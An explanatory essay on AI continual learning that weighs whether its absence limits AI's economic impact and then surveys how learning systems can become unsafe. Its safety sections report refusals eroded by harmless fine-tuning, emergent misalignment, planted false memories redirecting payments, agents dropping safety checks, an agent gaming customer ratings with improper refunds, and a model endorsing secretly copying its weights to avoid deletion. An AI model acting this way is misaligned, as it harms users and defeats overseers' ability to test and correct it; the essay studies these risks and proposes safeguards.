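Today's products lack weight-level learning for several reasons. Transformer points out that if every piece of feedback changed a model's weights, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget much of its original training. Running separate weights for each customer is also expensive. Solving the technical problem of forgetting would therefore not be enough to make companies release the feature, because the risk of manipulation and the expense would remain.

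Other gaps are mainly technical. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago, told the publication Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and add new knowledge without overwriting the old. Today's products leave much of this to people, who write the training examples, define the rewards or tell the assistant what to remember.

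For preference updating, a maker could probably reduce misapplied preferences by adding a separate check before each answer, though this would take more computation. But detecting a change that the manager never mentions is still a technical problem.

Learning from the audit is the clearest technical gap, and no setting in any of these products turns that ability on. The hard part is credit assignment, not storage, since ChatGPT and Claude can already search past chats and a year of bookkeeping records takes up little space.

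## Does the bottleneck claim hold once the five abilities are separated?

Patel's original argument treats learning on the job as a single missing ability. Separating the five abilities turns it into five claims, one for each ability: AI systems cannot do whole jobs, and so cannot transform the economy, until they have that ability. Each claim is true only if today's systems lack the ability, no workaround can supply it while keeping the system cheaper than the worker it would replace, and large economic effects depend on it.

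### Five claims

The bottleneck claim fails for factual memory because a workaround exists. A frozen model can't store a new tax rate, but it can read the rate from a dated note, which takes almost no compute. Nearly every job involves keeping track of changing facts, so the ability is essential, but notes make it easy to provide. Systems still have trouble working out what else a new fact changes, such as the quarterly reserve, though a person can write a checklist for the consequences that come up often.

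For skill acquisition, whether the claim holds depends on how many people use the skill. A developer can train a common skill, such as operating accounting software, once for every customer. An agent can keep a firm's own procedures in a skill file and reread them each month. Rereading adds to the cost, as it did with KEEL, but the total can still be small compared with a clerk's hourly pay. An assistant that never becomes fluent can therefore still be cheap enough to do a lot of routine work. The claim is stronger for unwritten skills that matter in only one workplace, such as recognising macrophages on the biologist's slides.

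Agents lack a dependable way to consolidate experience. For repeated work of one kind, though, they can often manage by searching complete records of past cases, which did better than rewritten lessons in several experiments. A person who has noticed a pattern can also write the lesson for them. This takes little effort when the pattern is that one supplier is unreliable, but in a job that consists mostly of such patterns, like judging which borrowers will default, the person would have to do most of the job to teach it.

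No known product has the ability to learn from results that arrive months later. But people are also bad at this, as Sterman's beer experiment suggests. A bookkeeping assistant that learned nothing from the yearly audit might still do better than a clerk if it made fewer mistakes to begin with. The ability matters most when nobody can tell at the time whether the work is good, as in hiring, investing or choosing a strategy.

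Assistants usually follow stated preferences but often miss changes that people don't mention. The manager can fix the length of a memo with one sentence, and for most office work, stating a preference takes only a few seconds. It takes much longer when the work is right only if the client likes it. A video editor who needs the client to explain every cut saves the client little time, which was roughly Patel's complaint about his own editing tools.

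### When the weakest ability governs

A bottleneck is the stage of production that limits output. If a bakery's ovens limit it to 100 loaves an hour, a faster mixer produces no more bread. Economists call inputs like the mixer and the ovens complements, because more of one makes the other more useful. Inputs are substitutes when one can replace another. The bottleneck claim assumes that the abilities are complements.

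Suppose a job succeeds only if the assistant gets all five kinds of learning right, and a failure in one doesn't affect the others. Give it invented scores of 0.95 for factual memory, 0.9 for skill acquisition, 0.6 for consolidation, 0.5 for delayed feedback and 0.9 for preference updating. Its chance of success is

0.95 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 0.23

Raising the weakest ability's score from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the assistant's success rate from about 23% to about 42%. Making factual memory perfect lifts it only to about 24%. As long as one score is 0.5, the assistant can't succeed more than half the time, however good the other abilities become.

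The economist Michael Kremer modelled production this way in his 1993 O-ring theory, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In December 2025 Patel wrote that white-collar work has "O-ring dynamics", and that a disproportionate share of its value therefore comes from the best workers. By that reasoning, a model that matches the median worker is worth less than it seems.

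The result changes if someone or something can fill in for a weak ability. If s is the assistant's score and c is the share of its failures that others put right, the effective score is

s + (1 − s) × c

Suppose an accountant reviews the books each month and catches 80% of the mistakes that come from the assistant's failure to learn from audits. The effective score for delayed feedback becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, so the job again succeeds about 42% of the time, although the assistant has learned nothing new. If a developer then raises the assistant's own score from 0.5 to 0.9, the effective score rises to 0.98 and the job succeeds about 45% of the time. The same improvement in the assistant adds more than 18 percentage points to the success rate without the accountant, but less than 4 with one.

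Multiplication suits jobs, such as managing a building project, in which one worker makes a chain of decisions over months, nobody checks the steps, and one failure can spoil the result. Substitution suits work that divides into pieces a person or program can check within a day or so, such as translating documents, answering customers' questions or writing software with automatic tests. Most jobs contain both kinds of work, and a firm can divide a job so that people keep the part that depends on long experience.

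This is why a system can fail at whole jobs and still change the economy. Patel put the upper limit for the models of June 2025 at 25% of white-collar jobs, and even half of that would be an enormous change. Transformer quotes Mowshowitz as saying that models stuck at roughly their current level without continual learning would still have "a transformational impact".

### What frozen models have done

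METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It projected that in under a decade, even if the measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, agents would be able to do a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. The models made these gains without learning after release.

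This is good evidence that developers can extend what models do without continual learning, but it is less direct evidence about whole jobs. METR wants its human times to reflect a new hire or contractor who knows the field but has never worked on the project. The measure therefore leaves out whatever a worker gains from a year in the same job, which is the advantage Patel means.

Anthropic's use of its own models is closer to real work. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports the company's claim that Claude had written 80% of the code merged into its software. Software suits frozen models unusually well because the code records what earlier workers did, automatic tests give quick feedback, and engineers can put their advice in a file that every agent reads. In most offices, much of that knowledge exists only in people's heads.

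A share of the code is also not a share of the job. Suppose engineers spend 30% of their time writing code and Claude takes over 80% of that. The engineers save 24% of their time, so they work about 1.3 times as fast:

1 / (1 − 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 1.32

The 30% is invented, but the calculation shows how a company could automate most of its coding and find that something else now takes up most of the time.

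In November 2026 METR published a study, commissioned by Anthropic, of the company's research. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), a newsletter essay by an OpenAI employee, quotes the main finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Salvaggio reports that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic removed the most useful evidence from the public version, saying it might help competitors. Critics quoted in *Iron Makes Iron* add that the company's spending on computing has been growing even faster than its models' abilities, which could account for some of the progress.

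If the finding is roughly right, AI systems with frozen weights would be speeding up research and bringing the next model sooner. That matters to the bottleneck claim because retraining is one of the workarounds.

OpenAI's researchers also seem to value agents that can't learn on the job above a colleague who can. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports an internal poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. The poll is small, its respondents build the product, and it measures only what they say they would choose. It is still some evidence against the view that the ability to learn on the job is what makes a worker valuable.

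### Why people still step in

In September 2026 OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, the agents had needed human intervention at least once in more than half of their successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that agents rarely did high-level planning.

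OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a second post with the same main title, gave newer figures on 18 November, this time for tasks that agents completed alone. Estimated success rose from 13% in March to 35% in October on four-to-eight-hour tasks, and from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks. Newer models and better harnesses could produce this rise without any continual learning. According to Infobae, OpenAI cautioned that some of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate.

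An agent that fails two thirds of the time on a day's work is missing something, but not necessarily continual learning. One test is whether a person would still have had to intervene if the agent had remembered its earlier work. If a researcher tells the agent for the third time that one group of machines loses jobs overnight, that supports the bottleneck claim, because a human colleague would have remembered. Having to point out that an experiment can't distinguish between two explanations doesn't support it, because a capable newcomer would have seen the problem on the first day.

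OpenAI doesn't sort interventions this way when it reports success rates, and its breakdown by kind of work fits both explanations. Agents succeeded alone at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those launching them, and 25% of those writing code for the systems that run finished models. The last kind may be hard because it takes more skill, or because it depends on a large body of in-house software that engineers learn over years.

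The researchers' complaints are similarly ambiguous. Some told the company that agents lack "research taste" and produce poor work that people must review closely before building on it. Scientists acquire taste partly by seeing, over many years, which ideas worked out, so agents could lack it because they fail to learn from delayed feedback. The cause could also be weak reasoning, which better training would fix.

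John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, leans towards the second kind of explanation. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a podcast discussion about AI systems that build better AI systems, he says that progress gets held up where models are weaker, have worse judgement or can't check their own work well enough. He says each new model amazes people, then starts to feel dumb after a month or so. He adds that a model that can write far more code than a person doesn't make that person 100 times more productive.

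In an older METR experiment, described in the *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, 61 experts made 71 attempts at seven machine-learning research tasks, and agents built on two models from 2024 tried the same tasks. With two hours to work, every agent did better than the people. With eight hours, the people exceeded the agents' best scores and were still improving quickly. The people may have pulled ahead because they were learning the problem as they worked. The agents may also have got stuck on errors they couldn't recover from, and models have improved greatly since then.

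Patel also bases his claim on how little firms spend on AI compared with wages. In December 2025 he wrote that knowledge workers together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and that AI companies' revenue was about four orders of magnitude lower. He rejected the usual explanation that firms adopt technology slowly. Borrowing a comparison from Byrnes, he noted that skilled immigrants fit into a new economy at once, and argued that an AI worker should be even easier to hire because it could read a company's files in minutes. This is a persuasive argument that the models of 2025 lacked something, but we can't tell from low revenue which ability was missing.

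### Patel's change of forecast

Patel has since changed his mind about what the missing ability prevents. In December 2025 he found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's learning abilities could discover how to build human-level AI. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published on 13 November, he expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

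The main reason is that models have recently solved many open problems in mathematics. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics they are good at, because a program can quickly check whether a change made a model train better. Developers also care more about whether a method works than about understanding why.

He still holds the claim about jobs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), recorded later that month, he says that the missing learning abilities still impair productivity. His example is that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics, but can't be his video editor. He also points out that IT makes up about 1% of the economy and that well-defined coding tasks are only a small part of IT.

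The two positions are compatible. Today's models may be unable to do most jobs because they don't learn while working, and may still help to invent successors that do. But this makes the claim much less important as a forecast. If a frozen model can speed up the research that removes the bottleneck, then the bottleneck's existence today is weak evidence of how long the transformation will take. This argument depends on his comparison with mathematics. OpenAI's finding that agents still fail at most of the code for running its models suggests that parts of AI research are harder to automate than proofs.

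### Objections to separating the abilities

One objection to treating the claim as five claims is that the abilities work only together. When the auditor finds a mistake, the clerk has to remember the entry, work out the cause, draw a lesson with the right scope and apply it until it becomes routine. A system could do well on a separate test of each ability but still fail to pass results from one to the next. If each of the five abilities succeeds 90% of the time, multiplying the rates gives about 59%. Adding three handoffs between them, each with the same success rate, would reduce that to about 43%.

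Liu raises a practical version of this problem in his interview with Transformer. When several learning systems operate at once, he says, a model becomes hard to control, and "when something goes wrong, you don't really know who's making the mistakes." This is a good reason to test whole jobs as well as single abilities. The abilities are still separate, though, because one can fail while another works. In Yoon and colleagues' experiment, for instance, models recalled every stored preference but still used the wrong ones in formal letters.

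The other objection is that one mechanism might supply all five abilities, in which case counting them separately overstates the gap. Sutton and Javed want to build a single agent that learns continuously from its own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's summary, Engram's founders call memory and continual learning "two sides of the same coin" and the real bottleneck in AI, and they imagine everyone having a model that is always training. Both Engram and Sutton and Javed's company are selling the idea, and Sequoia Capital is an investment firm, but there is a precedent for one mechanism supplying several abilities. Patel notes that researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and it also turned out to be good at generating text and images.

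The researchers in Patel's September discussion describe a less elegant form of the same idea. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese news report on the conversation, all three expected developers to go from releasing a new model every three months to releasing one every week, then every day and eventually every hour, at which point they would consider continual learning solved.

Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the company Baseten, said that when a developer keeps updating a model for a single firm, ordinary fine-tuning and distillation cause catastrophic forgetting after hundreds of small updates. Reinforcement learning changes the weights much less, so it preserves general abilities better but adds little new knowledge. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, added that a model trained indefinitely eventually stops improving, so developers start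 again with a new one.

Even hourly updates would not provide all five abilities. They could add new facts and common skills quickly, but an audit would still arrive months after the entries it covers, and the manager would still not have said that they want shorter memos. A single mechanism would have to learn from such limited evidence before the five claims could be treated as one.

### Is continual learning necessary for anything?

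Lampinen thinks continual learning is very important, but cautions in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that it is "not obviously a necessary feature for achieving any particular goal" with AI. With enough data and computing power, a developer can get new results in a field from a system that doesn't learn the field efficiently.

This point concerns one goal at a time, but the bottleneck claim concerns many goals at once. Inefficient training can be worthwhile for mathematics, where one result is useful to everyone, but a developer can't put the same effort into every laboratory's slides and every firm's suppliers. The caution is therefore strongest for large, widely shared problems and weakest for the thousands of small local tasks that fill most jobs.

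The researchers in Patel's discussion disagreed about the same question, though they were not answering Lampinen. Patel asked them what technical reasons there might be for the world not having changed radically by 2036. Millidge's default answer combined two failures: models would not generalise beyond what people had put into tests and training environments, and continual learning would prove extremely hard. He thought this unlikely. Schulman agreed with the scenario but stressed judgement and self-checking.

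O'Neill gave continual learning the most weight. He expected AI to take 5 to 10 years to surpass the best human experts at all thinking work, while Schulman expected 3 to 4. O'Neill's estimate was longer because so much of the world's work requires continual learning and combining very long contexts. 张 reports that he called both systemic weaknesses of current models.

Yet O'Neill expected a general AI remote worker, able to carry out complex month-long projects with other people, in about a year for work with good software interfaces and about two years for work that depends on a web browser. Schulman also expected a usable version in about a year, better at some things than others. Millidge said three years because real work contains many small, scattered tasks. These quick guesses by three people in the industry imply that large economic effects could come well before AI systems learn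 as people do, even in the view of the researcher who thinks learning matters most.

Millidge added that some specialised fields will lag further behind because nobody will allocate the computing power to teach models things they could in theory learn. The obstacle in those fields would be that the teaching isn't worth the computing power it takes, and a more efficient learner would help by making more of it worthwhile.

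## Which kinds of learning make AI systems harder to keep safe and oversee?

Before releasing a model, AI developers and outside testers test its safety, for example by checking whether it will write malicious software or give useful help with biological weapons. The results describe the product people use only if the product stays the same after testing. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, argue that such tests assume a system behaves the same way over time and for every user. A system that learns from use breaks both assumptions.

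Suppose a developer tests the bookkeeping assistant in January and finds that it always phones a supplier before changing the bank account it pays. By June, 3,200 firms use it, and each copy has its own notes, so any of them may have learned to skip the call. The developer can rely on the January test for every copy only if the assistant stays the same. According to *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), the abstract of a conference talk, many methods for making models behave as intended also assume a single model that doesn't change.

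### Can people read the change, and how far can it go?

A 2026 series of forum posts, *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, draws two distinctions that apply to every kind of learning. The post that explains them is *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*

The risks are much more severe when people can't read what a system has learned and nothing limits how far it can move from the version that testers examined. A manager can open a note containing the instruction "pay Marlow Packaging without phoning", but nobody can look up that sentence in a model's weights. The post calls updates unbounded if the system can drift arbitrarily far from the tested version, and bounded if there is a limit. Readability and boundedness are both matters of degree.

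Text usually does better on both counts. If the weights are frozen, deleting every saved note leaves exactly the model the developer tested, whereas undoing a change to the weights means going back to a saved copy.

Notes stored as text can be hard to oversee too. Under the plan in *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an assistant writes about 10,000 tokens of notes a day, or roughly 7,500 words, which would take a person half an hour to read at 250 words a minute. Notes can also greatly change a frozen model's behaviour. Changes to trained weights can also be limited. For example, a LoRA addition for one customer has a fixed size, and the provider can detach it.

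### Harmless training can weaken refusals

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by adjusting the same weights that hold its other abilities. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that nothing protects these "safety weights" from later learning, so a model can forget its safety training just as it can forget how to do a task.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and helpful answers. They then gave each model 330 requests that Meta's and OpenAI's usage rules prohibit, and GPT-4 rated the answers for harm from 1 to 5. The share of answers rated 5, the most harmful, rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2.

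Safety generally fell further when the researchers used larger update steps and smaller batches of examples. An assistant that trained every night at one firm would have only small batches. Fraud, the category a bookkeeper's employer should worry about, was among those where refusals weakened most consistently.

Adding examples of proper refusals to the training data helped only partly. With 250 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000, it was 22.1%, still four times the rate before fine-tuning.

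These are old models, but later work finds the same effect. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training newer open models on school-level maths problems with LoRA made them substantially less safe, though training on harmful material did more damage. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the success rate of attempts to get past a model's refusals from single digits to as high as 87.12%. That is a worst case, because the researchers selected the recordings instead of sampling them at random.

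After such training, the audio models could still detect harmful requests but no longer refused them. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that fine-tuning text models disrupts the mechanism that leads to a refusal. This would explain why refusals are so easy to damage and why developers can recover them.

A model can also become less safe by training on its own work. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested models that had improved by writing and solving their own coding tasks. Safety scores fell in every case, although the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. An agent that had trained itself to operate a computer stopped avoiding phishing websites, which it had recognised before.

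### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Training a model on bad examples in one area can make it behave badly in unrelated areas. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the experiment that made this known, in which Jan Betley and others fine-tuned models on code with security flaws. The models wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic and harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the training data presented the insecure code as teaching material.

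According to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), other groups have reproduced the effect with bad medical advice and with examples of models cheating on their reward. The paper also notes the objection that training on one narrow kind of data is an unrealistic stand-in for full training, which mixes in a lot of ordinary material. This objection is weaker for continual learning, because an assistant that trains on one firm's work does see narrow material. If that firm regularly records expenses in the wrong year, some of the material is also bad. It is still unknown whether mildly bad bookkeeping would have the same effect as insecure code.

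Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misbehaviour as broad but uneven across test questions, so a short safety test could easily miss it. It can also be hard to remove. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), further training on harmless data only partly restored good behaviour. In one example from the paper, the judge's misalignment score fell from 95 to 55.

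### Planted facts, and facts that change behaviour

An agent that saves facts can also save false ones. Suppose a fraudster emails the agent to say that a supplier, Marlow Packaging, has changed banks, and the agent saves the new account number. Three weeks later, it pays an invoice into that account. Checking the payment request for signs of an attack doesn't help, because the request is genuine. Ding and colleagues describe this as a danger specific to agents with lasting memory, since the planted note can take effect long after the attack.

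Learning a fact can also change how a model behaves. Juggins (2026), in *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour*, used the synthetic-document method of Slocum and colleagues to teach the open model Qwen3-32B the invented fact that in 2027 a prestigious research group would conclude that the most advanced AI systems count as moral persons.

Juggins then asked 50 questions about an AI that had taken money from its user, and the share of answers that sided with the AI rose from almost zero to 38%. The share rose even more when the fact was in the prompt instead of the weights, so keeping a fact as text does not make it less influential. In longer interviews about AI welfare, the trained model called itself a moral person and endorsed secretly copying its own weights to avoid deletion. In five workplace scenarios that also set human interests against an AI's, the trained model behaved much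 like the original.

These results come from one fact, one model and at most five conversations per scenario, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain. But if a new fact shifts behaviour mainly on related subjects, a general safety test may miss the change.

### Procedures that leave out the safety step

Agents write skill files from work that went well, and safety checks rarely make the difference between success and failure. Suppose one request in 1,000 to change a supplier's bank account is fraudulent. A record of 50 such changes contains at least one fraud with a probability of

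1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

In the other 95% of cases, the record shows phone calls that took time and changed nothing. An agent that writes the most efficient procedure from that record may reasonably drop the calls.

Shao and colleagues tested tools that agents write and reuse. In each of 25 cases, an agent first did a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, and could save a tool for it. It then got a similar task with a hidden danger, such as an archive built to overwrite system files. Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. The paper's introduction gives "over 76%", but only GPT-4o reached 76%. Sometimes the tool was flawed, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without a check that the new situation required.

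The researchers found a similar problem with a saved workflow. A program improved how an agent solved coding problems by having it make three attempts and pick the best. After this seemingly harmless change, refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the selection step favoured the most detailed answer, even when the detail was dangerous.

### Lessons that turn into rules

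When an AI system repeatedly rewrites a lesson, it can drop the conditions on when the lesson applies, including some that exist for safety. In a simulation by Shao and colleagues, a customer-service agent kept records of its cases and the ratings customers gave it. It behaved well for more than 50 rounds. Then it received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund and began to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings, and its safety collapsed at round 60.

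They also gave seven leading models manually written records of past successes in sales, service, medicine and finance, followed by a new request. The models acted against the interests of the user or the firm 71.8% of the time on average, and never did so without the records. In one case, past patients had liked being told to breathe deeply, and the model gave the same advice to someone who had been shot.

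In another test, an agent with frozen weights spent three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs and wrote down general strategies. With those strategies in its context, its refusal rate for requests to write harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, even though a reviewer could have read every strategy and found nothing wrong. Because the comparison was with an empty memory, the test doesn't show whether the strategies themselves or just the extra programming text caused the drop.

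An agent might also generalise about its own goals. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that an agent told to be both helpful and honest will meet cases where the two conflict, and may settle on a general rule that one comes first. An agent without memory would lose that rule when the session ends. Westover and Khandelwal co-wrote a scenario in which an agent with long-term memory sometimes revises its values on purpose and at other times finds that its attitudes have changed without knowing why. These are arguments, and researchers disagree about how likely agents are to question their main goals.

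### Learning to please

AI systems often learn from approval when results arrive late, and OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update showed how that can go wrong. If a system updated continuously, its developer would have less time to notice such a problem.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how refusals could erode this way. Suppose 100 people object when an assistant refuses a request, and 98 have good reasons. If the assistant gives in, all 100 are satisfied, including the two who want to do harm. A system that learns from satisfaction would count 100 successes, because the harm falls on someone else and may never be reported. Its standards can slip without anyone attacking it. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) studies a related mechanism. It trains a model to answer harmless requests it had wrongly refused and examines when this also makes the model answer harmful ones.

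A system that learns on the job can pick up bad habits because the job rewards them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time. It also notes that the simulated student in the OpenClaw-RL experiment wanted homework help that didn't look AI-written. The agent therefore learned to provide it.

Preference updating carries a milder form of the risk. A written profile of a user can make a model agree with them too readily, but the harness can leave the profile out when the task is to check the user's work. If training has changed the model's weights to make it more agreeable, the harness can't leave those changes out unless they are stored separately for that user.

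### One error, many copies

Sharing what is learned also shares the mistakes. Suppose each of 3,200 assistants has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of saving a harmful note. If each keeps its own memory, a given firm will probably go years without one. If all of them read and write the same memory, the chance that a harmful note enters it on any given day is

1 − 0.9999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.27

The figures are invented, but the comparison shows why *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* treats shared, unreadable memory as a separate risk. The post argues that an AI that wanted long-term influence would have more reason than others to pass on its goals, so such goals would spread most readily. Nobody has measured whether they do. Documented chatbot personas have spread by persuading people to copy prompts for them, but with a shared memory they would not need people to do this.

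Sharing also has an advantage, since one correction reaches every assistant.

### Rating the five abilities

No experiment compares all five abilities in both forms, so the ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above. They cover how much harm learning could do and how hard that harm would be to notice and undo.

| Ability | Kept as text | Trained into the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Factual memory | Moderate. Outsiders can plant false notes, but a user can trace and delete them. | Moderate. A false fact is hard to remove, though its effects may stay close to its subject. |
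| Skill acquisition | Moderate. A missing check is hard to spot in a procedure that works. | High. Practice on ordinary tasks can weaken refusals, and there is no procedure to inspect. |
| Consolidation | High. A rule can sound sensible after it has lost its conditions. | High. Narrow examples can change behaviour in unrelated areas. |
| Learning from sparse or delayed feedback | Moderate. Records of what earned approval can mislead, but they show what the approval was for. | Very high. The signal itself may reward harm, and a shared model passes the result to everyone. |
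| Preference updating | Low. The harness can omit a profile when the user needs correcting. | Moderate. Flattery is hard to detect, though a provider can detach weights trained for one user. |

### What learning makes easier

If a frozen model gives dangerous advice in a situation its developers did not foresee, it will give the same advice in every new session until somebody rewrites its instructions or releases a new version. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that developers could quickly retrain a learning system after such a failure, which might work better than adding another line to its prompt. But the post also says that a method that teaches skills well may not teach values equally well.

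Readable memory also gives overseers something a frozen model lacks, a view of what the agent chose to keep as well as what it did. An honest agent can also explain its past actions better if it has a record of them. For the bookkeeping assistant, a note that reads "manager approves faster when I leave out the cash-flow warning" would reveal a problem that might take months to find in the accounts.

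These benefits depend on how the system learns. Weight updates can speed up correction, but they don't leave written notes that a manager can read.

### Proposed safeguards

**Limits on drift.** The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes that a deployed model should stay within a measurable distance of the version that testers examined, with automatic retesting if it goes further. Choosing the measure is difficult. If the limit allowed 1% of answers to 10,000 test questions to change, and 50 of those questions asked for help with fraud, the model could reverse all 50 refusals and use only half its allowance. A limit would therefore have to protect particular behaviours. *RefusalGuard*, for example, preserves the internal structure behind refusals during fine-tuning. It kept much more of the models' safety than ordinary LoRA did, while still improving them at maths.

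Pacchiardi and colleagues say developers would ideally test a system after every update, but that this is infeasible when updates are frequent and differ between users. If a dangerous failure happens once in 1,000 attempts, it takes about 3,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Running that many tests after every update to an assistant that updates daily would take about 1.1 million tests a year. Testers would also have to use a copy and discard whatever it learned, or the assistant would learn from the tests.

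Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system changes as it learns, as well as testing single versions of it. Before release, developers would run the system through long series of simulated sessions, with both ordinary and hostile users, and record the range of behaviour it can develop. After release, other models would forecast how each copy's behaviour will change. The refund simulation shows how hard this could be, because developers who stopped testing after 50 rounds would have concluded that the agent was safe. Faking months of realistic memories is also difficult.

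**Approval of updates.** Someone can review a lesson before the system uses it. The FGSE system does this automatically for written lessons. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) describes a way to check a single memory entry. The researchers froze an agent's memory after 30 of 40 database tasks, then ran the last ten with the full memory and again without that entry. The difference between the runs shows the entry's effect. This is practical for the few entries that affect payments, but not for every entry.

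A warning in the prompt takes less work but is less reliable. When Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references and not as rules, unsafe choices in the handwritten cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Refusals by the bug-fixing agent rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. They also tested whether agents would refuse to adopt public code with hidden malicious parts. Telling agents to check the code for safety before adopting it raised one model's refusal rate from 7.28% to 69.0%.

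**Separate versions.** According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, companies will probably be reluctant to give the public systems whose weights can drift without limit. They might use such systems internally and release fixed snapshots after testing each one. Pre-release tests would then protect customers but not the company's own staff, who would use the version that is hardest to oversee. Pressure from freely available learning systems could also lead companies to relax these limits on public release.

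**Rollback**, or returning a system to an earlier state, is simplest when the system stores what it learns as text, but Ding and colleagues call it the rarest capability in the systems they surveyed. Deleting a note may leave behind summaries and procedures that the agent wrote from it. A system therefore needs a log that links each note to its source and to whatever the agent later based on it.

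A log can't undo what the assistant has already done outside its own memory. If it paid the fraudster's account, deleting the false note won't bring the money back. The firm could still require the phone call through its payment software, which would block any change of bank account until a person confirmed it, even if the assistant had forgotten the reason for the rule.
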